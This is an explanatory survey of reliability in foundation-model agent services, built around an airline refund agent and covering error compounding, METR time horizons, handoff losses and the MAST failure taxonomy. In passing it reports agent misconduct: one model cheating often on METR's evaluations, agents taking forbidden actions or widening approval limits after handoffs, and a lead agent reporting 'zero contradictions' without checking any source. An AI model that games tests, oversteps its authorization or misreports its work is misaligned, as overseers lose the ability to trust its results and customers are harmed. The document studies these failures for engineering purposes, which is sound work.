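# Reliability and Scalability of Services Built on Foundation-Model Agents

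## What an agent service is and what it means for one to be reliable

A foundation model is a large neural network, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, that people direct with written instructions to do many kinds of work. On its own, it only turns one piece of text into another. An agent is a foundation model that runs in a loop, where it chooses an action, receives the result and chooses again until it stops. Businesses now use agents for customer care, software maintenance and insurance paperwork. An agent service is the whole system that a business deploys, which consists of the model, the software around it, the tools it can use, its stored records, its permissions and the people who oversee it.

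Engineers have long defined reliability as the probability that a system runs without failure for a specified period in a specified environment. Applying that definition to an agent requires deciding what counts as a failure, which is difficult even for a simple task.

### A refund in ten steps

Suppose an airline lets an agent handle refunds by chat. The airline is invented, but its tools and rules come from *τ-bench* (2024), which tests agents on booking, changing, cancelling and refunding flights under a written policy, and from its successor, *τ²-Bench* (2025). A customer complains that the airline has cancelled a flight and asks for a refund.

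| Step | What the model produces | What comes back |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A message asking for the customer number, booking number and reason | The customer supplies them |
| 2 | Tool call: look up the customer | Gold member |
| 3 | Tool call: look up the booking | Two passengers at $320 each, return trip, paid by card, nothing flown yet |
| 4 | Tool call: status of the outbound flight | Cancelled by the airline |
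| 5 | Tool call: status of the return flight | Running as planned |
| 6 | Tool call: calculate 2 × 320 | 640 |
| 7 | A message proposing to cancel the trip, refund $640 and add a $200 travel certificate | The customer says yes |
| 8 | Tool call: cancel the booking | Booking cancelled, refund under way |
| 9 | Tool call: send the certificate | Certificate issued |
| 10 | A message saying that the refund will arrive in 5 to 7 business days | The run ends |

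A run is one attempt at one task, from the request to the final result. The harness, the ordinary software around the model, controls the run. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this process in OpenAI's coding agent, and the refund agent works the same way. At each step the harness builds the context, the text the model receives, which consists of the airline's policy, a description of each tool and the whole conversation so far. The model answers with either a message to the user or a tool call, which is a request that the harness run a program or query an outside system. If the model makes a tool call, the harness carries it out, adds the result to the context and calls the model again.

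The context therefore grows with every step. Codex sends the full history each time instead of relying on the provider's server to store it, so the run's only memory is what the harness has saved. The refund harness also saves each message and result. Its record of model calls, tool calls, messages and results is called the trace of the run. A ten-step refund chat is far shorter than the context window, the most text a model can handle in one call, but a coding agent that makes hundreds of tool calls can fill it. When that happens, Codex replaces the history with a shorter version.

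Of the ten steps, only steps 8 and 9 have side effects, meaning that they change something in the outside world. The other eight involve only conversation, calculation, lookups or reporting the outcome. The policy permits a cancellation within 24 hours of booking or when the airline has cancelled the flight, but the cancellation tool enforces neither condition. The rules, which *How Can Input Reformulation Improve Tool Usage Accuracy* (2025) reprints, include a warning to the agent that the API "does not check these". Unless the airline adds its own check, only the model's reading of the policy prevents the $640 from going to a customer who isn't entitled to it.

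The loop stops when the model produces a message instead of a tool call. To decide when to stop, the harness checks only the form of the output, not whether anyone has received a refund. If the model wrote at step 8 that it had cancelled the booking but had not called the tool, the loop would stop there, as it does at step 10.

### Faults, errors and failures

The standard vocabulary for such mishaps predates agents. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a failure as an event in which the delivered service deviates from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the established or supposed cause of an error.

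Suppose the model enters the wrong date at step 4. This mistake is the fault. The tool correctly reports that the flight on that date is running, so the context now contains a false statement about the customer's flight, which is the error. If the model then refuses the refund, the service has failed. But the customer might paste in the cancellation email and the model might repeat the query with the right date, which would remove the error before it did any harm. Avižienis and colleagues stress that many errors never reach the user. They also point out that one component's failure is a fault for the next component. For example, if the flight database returns stale data, the database has failed and the agent has to handle a fault.

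Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) apply these terms to agents in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*. They specify a task as S = (G, I, A, B), where G is the condition that must hold at the end, I the set of conditions that must stay true throughout, A the set of authorized actions and B the budget. For the refund, G requires that the booking is cancelled, $640 is on its way to the card and one certificate has been issued. One condition in I is that the customer's other bookings stay unchanged. A excludes any change to a booking before the customer has agreed, and B might be thirty model calls.

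Completing the task requires only G. Policy-compliant completion also requires that every action belong to A and that condition I be met wherever it applies. An agent that skips step 7 and cancels without asking has completed the task but broken the policy, and a test that checks only the final state of the database will pass it. Wang and colleagues also allow for safe termination, in which the agent stops or hands the case to a person under conditions set by the specification.

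Some failures have little to do with any agent's choices. Wang and colleagues searched the text of 184 failed runs in a public collection. Of these, 58 came from Magentic-One, a team of agents under an orchestrator (an agent or program that assigns work to other agents and combines their results). In 26 of those 58 runs, the model provider's content filter crashed the orchestrator, and the harness then returned a final answer that no agent had written. The count comes from a plain text search, so it does not depend on the AI annotator used for most of the study's other results. However, it covers only one system, so the 45% rate does not show how often other harnesses do this.

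### Available, correct and scalable

An agent service is available if it answers, and correct if it has done the task. Avižienis and colleagues define availability more strictly, as readiness for *correct* service, but a monitor that only checks for replies cannot measure that. A refund agent could answer every customer within two seconds and still get one refund in ten wrong. Customers know when the service is down, but they may not notice a wrong refund that comes with a confident message. Avižienis and colleagues call this an unsignaled failure, and most engineers now call it a silent one.

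Scalability means that the service stays available and correct as tasks, users or agents increase. Growth changes the kind of work as well as the amount. On a quiet day the airline may have two hundred refund chats, most of them like the one above. After a storm it may have twenty thousand in an afternoon, many from people halfway through a trip. Under the policy, the agent cannot cancel a partly flown trip and must transfer the customer to a person. The service then pushes against the model provider's limits in the same hour that the queue for human staff grows.

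### What differs from ordinary software

A conventional refund program gives the same result for the same booking, and an engineer who finds a bug can usually reproduce it. A foundation model produces its text by sampling, so two customers with identical bookings may get different tool calls and different answers. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, describes a team whose users complained that the system missed readily available information. Until the team added tracing in production, it could not tell whether the cause was poor queries, a bad choice of sources or broken tools.

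Variation also makes it hard to guarantee in advance how a system will behave. Alvanakis Apostolou, Bosch and Holmström Olsson (2026) interviewed 16 practitioners at 12 companies for *Agentic AI in Industry*. One company in a safety-regulated field had an experimental group of agents that assessed risks and produced a table of requirements. To use the agents for safety work, the company needed documented bounds on their behavior, which a non-deterministic system could not provide.

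The other difference is that wrong output can look just like right output. A broken program often crashes or prints nonsense, whereas a model can state a false refund rule in good English, or fill in a tool call with the correct format and the wrong booking number. Air Canada's chatbot gave a customer inaccurate information about bereavement fares, and a Canadian tribunal decided the resulting dispute in 2024. Wang and colleagues make the same point about stored data, which can be false even when an integrity check confirms that it is intact.

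Testing before release catches only some of this. *Reliability*, AWS's guidance page for agent builders, warns that an agent that works perfectly in tests may behave unpredictably once its context fills up or another agent it depends on becomes unavailable.

### What a reliability claim has to state

Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) argue in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* that a claim of reliability is valid only if it comes with a definition of failure, an operating envelope and evidence. If the airline announced only that its refund agent was 98% reliable, the claim would not meet this standard. The definition of failure has to cover unacceptable conduct as well as wrong results. The operating envelope sets out the intended users, the expected inputs, the assumptions about tools and the hostile conditions that the system should withstand. The evidence consists of tests before release,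 and monitoring and incident analysis afterwards.

A usable version of the airline's claim would define failure, state the envelope and give the evidence. It might count a run as a failure if it pays the wrong amount, cancels without consent or refuses a valid request. The envelope might be chats in English about unflown trips, with a named model version, the current tools and at most 500 conversations at once. The evidence might be 1,000 test runs and three months of audited cases. Pan, Hong and Xie add that the evidence may no longer hold when the prompt, the policy, the model or a tool changes, and that the operator must then retest whatever the change affects. They group the measurements under six headings, including consistency and recoverability, and finer schemes have as many as twelve metrics.

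An agent behaves reliably by their standard if it notices a gap in its own reasoning and passes the case to a person. They also count a right answer reached by invalid reasoning as a failure. This second rule is hard to apply because, as they acknowledge, the reasoning a model writes out may be an explanation made up after the fact.

Pan, Hong and Xie sort failures into four levels:

1. Component failures are those of the model, the data, the retrieval of documents or the serving infrastructure. The flight-status tool times out, or the model invents a fare rule.
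2. In an operational-loop failure each output may look plausible while the loop goes wrong. The agent picks the wrong tool, skips a check, retries without limit or calls for a person too late.
3. Agentic-conduct failures are breaches of authorization, honesty, privacy, safety, reversibility or oversight, such as cancelling a booking without the customer's yes.
4. Network and governance failures arise from the way agents are connected or supervised, as when a summary passed from one agent to another leaves out that half the trip is already flown.

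The difference between the second and third levels is the least obvious. The second concerns whether the loop carried out its checks and stopping rules, while the third concerns whether the resulting actions stayed within what the agent was allowed to do. A single incident can involve all four levels, and many of the failure modes that Pan, Hong and Xie list span two or three, so the scheme is more useful for deciding where to put a safeguard than for counting incidents. There is also little empirical evidence for it in agents so far. The paper's three worked cases concern self-driving cars, an image classifier and simulated vehicle sensors, and Pan, Hong and Xie report that no field repository yet records agent failures together with how much the agents were used.

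Describing the fourth level requires terms for its topology, the pattern of which agents pass messages to which. The refund agent is a single agent, with one loop that does everything. Independent agents work without exchanging messages, and something outside them collects their results. In a sequential topology, each agent hands its output to the next. One might look up the booking, another judge the claim and a third pay. In a flat or peer-to-peer topology, agents message one another directly and none is in charge. In a centralized topology, an orchestrator coordinates the other agents, and the topology is hierarchical if there are more orchestrators beneath the first. Hybrid topologies mix these patterns, for instance by letting an orchestrator's workers also consult each other. Pan, Hong and Xie associate a typical weakness with each of three topologies: sequential ones lose detail through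 repeated summarizing, centralized ones have a single point of failure in the coordinator, and densely linked peers can reinforce a false consensus.

### What deployed agents look like

*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest account of agents in real use. Between April and November 2025, the researchers interviewed 20 teams and ran an open survey. They began recruiting teams through their own professional contacts at large technology companies, then expanded the search from there. They advertised the survey through Berkeley events, a Berkeley online course, an industry meetup and social networks. Of 306 valid responses, they kept the 86 that described systems in production or in a pilot phase.

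These agents had limited autonomy. In 68% of the surveyed systems, the agent ran for at most 10 steps before a person intervened, and in 47% it ran for fewer than five. Fourteen of the 20 interviewed teams (70%) used off-the-shelf models with prompting and no further training. To evaluate output, 74% relied on people and 52% used a model, often alongside a person. Sixteen of the 20 teams fixed the sequence of work in advance. Many also limited the damage an agent could do by giving it read-only access or keeping it inside the company, where staff could catch its mistakes.

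Every survey question was optional, so the 68% is based on only 60 answers and the 74% on 31. The interviewed teams were mostly in the Americas, and Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues warn against treating the figures as fixed estimates of prevalence. They conclude that teams achieve reliability through simple, controllable designs. The interviews are evidence that practitioners believe this. But the study covers only systems that had reached users, and without comparable abandoned projects it cannot show that the design constraints made the systems reliable.

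Newer surveys suggest that agents are being given more freedom to act. Yaron (2026), in *The 2026 State of AI Engineering*, reports on 1,048 responses, mostly from experienced software engineers. Among those building with agents, the share whose agents can write to other systems rose from 52% to 89% in a year, which would make read-only access a much rarer protection. Human approval and limits on permissions were the most common controls. The two years' samples are separate, so some of the rise may reflect a change in who answered.

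Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used the company's model Claude to classify 998,481 tool calls made by customers' agents. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of the calls, and 0.8% appeared to be irreversible. Human involvement fell from 87% on the simplest tasks to 67% on complex ones. In Anthropic's own coding agent, the median stretch of uninterrupted work stayed at about 45 seconds, while the 99.9th percentile grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. Nearly half of the classified tool calls were for software engineering, where a test suite can catch many mistakes, but refund agents have no equivalent check.

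In a survey of 27 AI product companies for *AlphaEval* (2026), a benchmark built from companies' own tasks, 63% had little confidence that a model update improved their product. Seven had no explicit criteria for evaluating their agents, so they lacked the definition of failure that Pan, Hong and Xie require first.

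## How errors accumulate over the steps of a long task

Suppose an airline's refund agent takes ten steps to pay a customer. Each step is correct with probability 0.95, independently of the others, and any error makes the refund fail. The probability that all ten steps are correct is 0.95^10, or about 0.60, so about four refunds in ten would fail.

If an agent has probability p of getting each step right, a run of n steps succeeds with probability p^n. Engineers call this the series rule because it also describes components wired in series, where one failure stops the whole circuit. To achieve a success rate of P for the whole run, the agent needs a per-step accuracy of p = P^(1/n). For example, succeeding in 99% of 100-step runs requires p = 0.99^(1/100), or about 0.9999, which allows about one mistake per 10,000 steps. With 99% accuracy per step, a 10-step task would succeed about 90% of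 the time, but a 100-step task only about 37%.

### The half-life of an agent

A step is an awkward unit, since one agent may do in a single tool call what another does in five. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, measures a task by the time a person would need for it. In Ord's model the agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of that human time, however far it has already come. Survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies how long things last, calls this a constant hazard rate. It gives a success rate of

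S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

for a task of length t, where h is the agent's half-life, the length at which it succeeds half the time. Success halves with each further half-life, so doubling the length squares the success rate. An agent with a 50% chance of getting through Monday's work has a 25% chance of getting through Monday's and Tuesday's.

Setting S(t) = q and taking logarithms gives the length of the longest task the agent can do at success rate q, which is t = h × ln q / ln 0.5, where h is the half-life. This length is 0.32 of the half-life at 80% and 0.0145 at 99%, and each further nine of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, divides it by roughly ten. An agent that completes hour-long tasks half the time could therefore do 19-minute tasks at 80%, but only 52-second tasks at 99%.

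### METR's time horizons

Ord was trying to explain data from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes METR's method. METR pays professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It defines each task's length as the geometric mean of the successful attempts' completion times, or uses an estimate where it has no reliable human times. It runs each agent six times on every task, and reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating. It then fits a logistic curve of success against the logarithm of human time. The length at which the curve crosses 50% is the agent's 50% time horizon, which in Ord's model is the half-life. The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks the agent can do in terms of human time, and the agent usually works several times faster than a person.

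Ord's prediction can be compared directly with figures for three models from 2025. The figures for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet are the ones Ord used, and those for OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 are METR's, as collected in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025).

| Model | Length at 50% success | Length at 80% success | 80% length under a constant hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 minutes | 15 minutes | 19 minutes |
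| o3 | 92 minutes | 20 minutes | 30 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 137 minutes | 25 minutes | 44 minutes |

Ord considered the first row close enough, given the noise. But the predicted horizon is too long in all three rows, and METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), reported 80% horizons that were a quarter to a sixth as long as the 50% horizons, whereas a constant hazard predicts about a third. Agents are therefore less reliable on short tasks than their half-lives suggest. No such comparison exists for the 99% horizon, because METR would need many more very short tasks to measure it.

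Horizons have since grown a great deal. In March 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) put Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is wide because METR had few tasks that were long enough. METR measured several more models that spring, and a further update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), followed in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that the update shows OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra finishing tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length doubling every 3.6 months.

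*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) quotes an estimate of 26.7 hours for the 80% horizon (the length of task a model completes with 80% success) of the best model on September 1, 2026, extrapolated from general benchmark scores. Naam compares this with OpenAI's and Google's data on their own staff's use of AI, where the 80% horizons are about 12 and 9 minutes, or 133 and 177 times shorter. The gap makes METR's measurements a poor guide to how long an agent can run unattended in an office, though it doesn't make them wrong, because the two kinds of figure cover different work.

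Measured horizons also depend on the method. METR (2026) raised GPT-5's 50% horizon by 55% when it changed its task suite and testing software, and METR (2026) reported in a March note that correcting a modelling mistake cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model cheated so often that its result depended heavily on how the evaluators treated those runs. The growth rate is steadier. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that counting failed human attempts lengthens horizons by 28% to 47%, but that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

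*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reports that, across 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, difficulty for AI hardly changed between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take 30. This is a problem for the half-life model in particular, because a constant hazard per human minute would make the 30-minute tasks much harder.

### Whether the hazard falls or rises during a task

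Ord no longer assumes a constant hazard rate. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, quotes Ord's later conclusion that hazard rates "systematically decline as the task goes on". That conclusion rests on fits such as Hamilton's (2026), which use a curve with a shape parameter that is 1 for a constant hazard and lower for a falling one. Hamilton found values of 0.6 to 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for people. If this described single tasks, an agent that had survived the first hours would be less likely to fail in the later ones, and p^n would underestimate the chance of success on long runs.

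Zhao proves that horizon data cannot support this conclusion. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 10 minutes on half of its tasks and 10 hours on the other half. Its average success rate is then 47% on one-hour tasks and 44% on two-hour tasks. With a single half-life, it would have fallen from 47% to 22%. The agent fails nearly all the hard tasks at either length, so the average depends almost entirely on the easy ones, and the hazard seems to fall even though it is constant within every task. Such a mixture can produce METR's logistic curve whenever the 80% horizon is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon, as it is for o3 and GPT-5. GPT-5's runs also look like a mixture. METR reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and varied on the rest.

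Repeated runs can separate the two explanations. If a task has a constant hazard, the chance that four runs of it all succeed equals the chance that one run succeeds on a task four times as long. The 50% horizon for four successes in a row should then be a quarter of the horizon for a single success, however much tasks differ in difficulty. On METR's data it is only about 2.3 or 2.4 times shorter, a result Zhao takes from Merlet Echavarría (2026). In Zhao's model this corresponds to a shape parameter of about 1.6, so the hazard rises as the task goes on.

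The calculation assumes that the first hour of a two-hour task is exactly as hard as a one-hour task. Zhao tested this assumption and found that it did not hold.

### Longer inputs and earlier mistakes

Making a task longer can lower a model's accuracy on the early steps, although under the series rule later steps should make no difference to earlier ones. Zhao tested Qwen3-8B, a small open reasoning model, on 100 chains of simple arithmetic in which each result feeds the next. Each chain ran eight times at 48 steps and eight times with only its first 24 steps. The model got the first 24 steps right in 87.1% of runs when the chain ended there, but in only 71.6% when it continued to step 48. A second model, gpt-oss-20b, did 31.5 percentage points worse on the first 48 steps when the chain continued to step 96.

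Most of the effect on Qwen3-8B came from the longer input. The longer chain needs longer lists of numbers in the prompt, and lengthening the lists while asking for the same 24 results lowered the score by 11.5 points. Asking for more results lowered it by another 1.3. The longer lists added only 144 tokens (word fragments), and a single database record in a refund chat could add as much. On gpt-oss-20b, the lists accounted for about half the effect. Zhao cites other experiments whose explanations differ. Li and colleagues (2026) attribute the effect to an implicit limit on how much reasoning the model does, while Chen and colleagues (2026) found that the number of items matters more than the length of the context.

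The error rate also rose within a run. In the first experiment, the chance of getting all 48 steps right was 49.5 percentage points lower than it would have been if the error rate had stayed at its average over the first 24 steps. Zhao counts only the first mistake in each run, so earlier mistakes cannot explain the rise.

An agent's mistakes can also cause later ones. During training, a language model mostly continues text written by people, but in use it continues from its own output, including any mistakes. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, trace this concern to work from 2015 and argue that after a serious error, the model goes on to write text consistent with that error. After looking up the wrong date at step 4, the refund agent may explain to the customer why no refund is due, and then offer to rebook a flight that doesn't exist.

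This effect, often called self-conditioning, makes mistakes cluster, so the same average error rate produces fewer failed runs. For example, if 100 refunds of ten steps each contain 50 wrong steps in total, about 40 refunds fail when the mistakes are independent, but only 10 fail when each failed refund contains five mistakes. An engineer who counts wrong steps in traces and applies p^n will therefore overestimate the number of failed runs. However, the runs that fail will be further from correct and harder to fix.

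The evidence on current models is thin. Zhao's experiments date from November 2026, but they used two 2025 models far smaller than the leading ones, on a task that involves no tools. Models have become better at recovering from mistakes since GPT-4. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, METR's staff read 31 failed runs by a 2023 version of GPT-4 and 32 by a newer model, and found that the newer one much more often adapted to its mistakes instead of repeating the failed action. But the sample is small, and it doesn't show how often leading models in 2026 build on a mistake they haven't noticed.

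### Repairs and decisive steps

Under the series rule, any mistake makes the whole task fail. If the agent notices and repairs a fraction r of its mistakes before they do harm, the chance that a step causes a failure falls from 1 − p to (1 − p)(1 − r). With p = 0.95 and r = 0.8, one step in a hundred causes a failure, and the refund succeeds 90% of the time instead of 60%. Checks before an action and voting among several copies at each step can also lower the chance that a step causes a failure.

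People may do better than agents on long tasks because they correct their mistakes. In METR's data, people succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. If their risk of failure had stayed constant throughout a task, their success rate would have fallen to 6% at 12 hours, but it was still above 20%. Ord suggests that people may have been better at correcting earlier failures, but notes that combining results from people of different ability would produce the same pattern.

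Steps also differ in how much depends on them. A clumsy greeting at step 1 costs nothing, while a misread cancellation status decides the case. Arbuzov and colleagues propose a formula with two error rates:

P = (1 − e_key)^k × (1 − e_non)^(n−k)

Here k of the n units are decisive, with error rate e_key, and the rest have a much lower rate e_non. If three of the refund's steps are decisive and each is 95% reliable, and the other seven are each 99.9% reliable, the run succeeds 85% of the time. Spending and checking are therefore best concentrated on those three steps.

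Arbuzov and colleagues argue that the chance of success need not fall exponentially as output gets longer. Only about 9% of tokens in ordinary text depend strongly on distant context. If the number of these decisive tokens grows more slowly than the text, or stops growing, long outputs lose little or no reliability. But they also describe the decisive share as stable, in which case reliability still decays exponentially, only more slowly. With a 1% error rate on 9% of tokens and none elsewhere, a 1,000-token answer is right 40% of the time and a 10,000-token answer almost never. They acknowledge that nobody has measured the three quantities in their argument together on one benchmark, and they leave it to future work to connect the argument to an agent's steps. Their case against treating all tokens alike is sound, but how the number of decisive tokens grows in an agent's task is an open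 question.

### When the loop itself goes wrong

Some runs fail even though no single step looks wrong, because the agent repeats itself, drifts from its goal, stops too soon or doesn't stop. Ordinary code in the harness can limit each of these failures.

An agent repeats itself when an action fails and the result adds no new information. The next context is almost identical to the last, so the model is likely to choose the same action again. The harness can compare each tool call and its result with earlier ones, and after two or three identical pairs it can block the call or hand the case to a person. It has to compare results as well as calls because an agent may have good reason to repeat a call, such as checking a flight's status every few minutes.

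Agents are most likely to lose track of the goal after the harness has shortened the history. A summary may record that the customer wants a refund but omit that she refused to give up the return flight. The remedy is to store the original request, the policy and the customer's decisions outside the history and insert them unchanged into every context.

An agent can stop before finishing a task because any message without a tool call ends the loop, even if the agent has only said it will cancel a booking. Before closing the case, the harness can check the booking system and, if the booking is still active, return that result to the model.

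The harness needs limits on steps, tokens, time and money to end runs that would otherwise never stop. Cost grows faster than the number of steps because the model processes the whole history again at each step. If every step adds one page, the model processes 55 pages in a 10-step run and 5,050 in a 100-step run. When a run reaches a limit, the harness should stop the agent and give a person the trace, which is much safer than letting the model write a final answer as though it had finished.

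A step limit set too low turns slow successes into failures, which is why METR checks that its agents had enough tokens before it accepts a result. An operator can set the limit well above the number of steps that nearly all successful runs take, perhaps at 30 for the refund. But an agent stuck at step 9 could still do harm by sending twenty certificates before it reached step 30, so actions with side effects need their own, lower limits, such as one certificate per booking.

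Human intervention is the tightest limit in common use on how long an agent runs on its own. In most of the systems that Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues surveyed, a person stepped in within ten steps. If each step has a 99% chance of being correct, a ten-step run has about a one in ten chance of going wrong. If the person catches the mistake, the agent has to redo at most ten steps.

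## How mistakes start and spread between agents

Agents that share a task pass work to each other through handoffs, in which the sending agent summarizes its context in a message. The receiving agent treats that message as fact, usually without seeing the tool results or conversation behind it. If the message omits something, later agents can't tell that anything is missing.

Suppose the airline splits its refund service among four agents that work in sequence. The first looks up the booking, the second judges the claim, the third drafts the resolution and the fourth makes the payment. A customer has already flown out when the airline cancels the flight home. Claims for partly flown trips should go to a person, but only the lookup agent's instructions contain that rule.

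| Handoff | Message | What the next agent lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup to claims | Airline cancelled the return flight. Outbound flown. Two passengers, $640 paid by card. | The rule about partly flown trips |
| Claims to resolution | Airline cancellation, so a refund is due. $640, card. | The rule, and the fact that triggers it |
| Resolution to payment | Approved: cancel the booking and refund $640. | The rule, the fact and the reason for the refund |

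The payment agent then cancels the trip and refunds the whole fare, including the half the customer has used. The fault is in the first message, three handoffs before the failure appears. No agent has invented anything, and the payment agent has correctly followed the message it received.

*Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* offers a way to measure this loss. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) compares an agent's chance of success when it starts from a summary with its chance when it starts from all the earlier material. If the length of the context has no effect on accuracy, the handoff tax is

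h = ln(P_full / P_summary)

For example, if the agent succeeds 95% of the time with the full material and 90% with the summary, h is about 0.054. Three such handoffs multiply the chance of success by (0.90/0.95)³, or about 0.85. A longer summary lowers h if it keeps everything in the shorter one. But passing everything on has a drawback too, because long inputs make models less accurate.

### What a summary loses

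Summaries lose rules more easily than facts. In *Facts Without Rules*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) wrote 36 scenarios that mix facts the next agent needs with restrictions on their use, such as an instruction to keep an appointment out of a report. Under a 25-word limit, three models dropped between 25% and 39% of the restrictions entirely, but none of the facts. Most of the restrictions survived when the word limit was less tight. Losses also grew over three handoffs when each agent could recall only part of the previous message, but there was no clear decline when agents passed on the whole message.

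A message can also keep a rule but no longer present it as binding. In *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) had one model identify a missing approval, another write the handoff and a third choose an action from that handoff alone. The first model identified the missing approval in all 1,296 episodes. After compression through several simulated stages, 97.2% of the handoffs no longer presented it as a bar to action, and the final model took a forbidden action in 31.9% of episodes. Handoffs that left the approval for a later agent to sort out lost the bar less often (76.7%) but led to more forbidden actions (60.8%).

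A handoff message can therefore be damaged even when the final model acts correctly. In a separate test, Sun and colleagues took 64 handoffs that led to forbidden actions 85.2% of the time. Telling the final model to check for authorization cut the rate to 1.6%, although the handoffs were as damaged as before. Any other agent that read them would have faced the same risk. The final model had instructions to treat the handoff as authoritative and not to let mere caveats stop it, which partly explains the rates of forbidden action but does not affect the damage to the messages.

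Such losses can happen because the writer doesn't know what the reader will need. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) found that writers leave out observations whose importance is not yet clear. The lookup agent might likewise omit the flown outbound flight if its instructions mentioned only airline cancellations.

### The MAST taxonomy

The most widely used classification of failures in teams of agents is MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, built it from runs of existing systems instead of starting with a list of expected failures. Six experts studied 150 traces and refined the categories until annotators agreed on them, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.88. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect. After reaching a kappa of 0.77 against the experts, a language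 model applied the categories to a larger collection of 1,642 traces from seven software frameworks for building teams of agents.

| Group | Failure mode | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| System design (44.2%) | Repeating finished steps | 15.7% |
| | Not knowing when to stop | 12.4% |
| | Disobeying the task specification | 11.8% |
| | Losing conversation history | 2.8% |
| | Disobeying the role specification | 1.5% |
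| Inter-agent misalignment (32.3%) | Acting against one's own stated reasoning | 13.2% |
| | Drifting from the task | 7.4% |
| | Failing to ask for clarification | 6.8% |
| | Restarting the conversation | 2.2% |
| | Ignoring another agent's input | 1.9% |
| | Withholding information | under 1% |
| Task verification (23.5%) | Wrong verification | 9.1% |
| | Missing or incomplete verification | 8.2% |
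| | Stopping too early | 6.2% |

A single agent can produce many of these failures, such as repeating steps, missing the point at which it should stop, or acting against its own reasoning. The failure modes closest to the refund example, withholding information and ignoring another agent's input, make up less than 3% of the total. Lost conditions may be more common than this figure suggests, because a message that omits a condition can look complete. An annotator may then notice only the later mistake and record it as wrong verification or a breach of the task.

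Cemri and colleagues also tried to fix ChatDev, a framework whose agents play the roles in a software company. Clearer role descriptions raised its success rate by 9.4 percentage points with the same model, and adding a check against the overall objective raised it by 15.6. The system's design therefore accounts for some of the failures, though neither change removed them all.

Other texts give different shares because the taxonomy has changed. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), for instance, quotes 41.8%, 36.9% and 21.3% from an earlier version based on just over 200 traces. The traces also come from old models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Qwen2.5 and CodeLlama), so the percentages are a poor guide to a service built in late 2026, though the list of failure modes has held up better.

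### What studies of newer models find

Wrong verification is still more common in failed runs than in successful ones. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applies MAST to agents that carry out investigations. With Gemini 3 Flash, wrong verification appeared in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones, compared with 83% and 43% for Kimi K2 and 94% and 50% for GPT-OSS-120B. It often didn't prevent success with the last two models, since it appeared in about half of their successful runs.

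Agents can also reach a correct answer without working as a team. In *Superficial Success vs. Internal Breakdown*, Jang and Kim (2026) studied systems that learn their roles and connections from training tasks, then applied them to other subjects. A model labelled 100 of the logs with MAST's categories, and 59.1% of the errors concerned roles or communication. In one case, an agent assigned to validate earlier work ignored it and solved the problem again. The answer was still correct because a single model could solve the problem alone.

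Agents may also see a correction and not adopt it. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) analysed 3,211 failed debates in which agents exchanged answers over several rounds. In 94.9% of them, the agents failed to recover from a mistake, for example by ignoring a correction or drifting away from a right answer. That figure is partly a result of selecting failed debates, because a debate that ended wrongly can't have recovered fully. The comparison with 500 successful debates is more informative. At least one error appeared in 91.2% of the successes, and reasoning errors were equally common in both groups, but a wrong framing persisted in 60% of the failures and only 8% of the successes.

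Agreement among agents makes mistakes harder to correct. When the initial majority in a debate was wrong, it stayed wrong about twice as often as it recovered, and groups overrode correct minorities more often than they adopted the minority's answer. Giving agents access to retrieved documents cut the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4% on two sets of questions, but increasing the team from three agents to seven did not significantly reduce it. The debates used open-weight models, several of them small, and involved little of the tool use and shared files found in real services.

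In the most relevant study of recent commercial models, *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026) examined agents working for different people or organizations. Each agent had private documents, tools and instructions, so none could inspect another's files. The researchers recorded more than 2,500 runs with models such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and identified 20 failure modes in four groups: finding and delegating to other agents, keeping records consistent, verifying claims, and conduct.

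In these runs, no agent fetched a document or queried a source again to check another agent's factual claim. One lead agent accepted a peer's quotations and filed its report with the words "Four distinct outlets, zero contradictions" without opening any of the four. Another said that an expert's report had not been provided, when an agent it had never contacted had the file. Agents also sometimes dropped, narrowed or widened price ceilings and approval requirements when they passed subtasks to one another.

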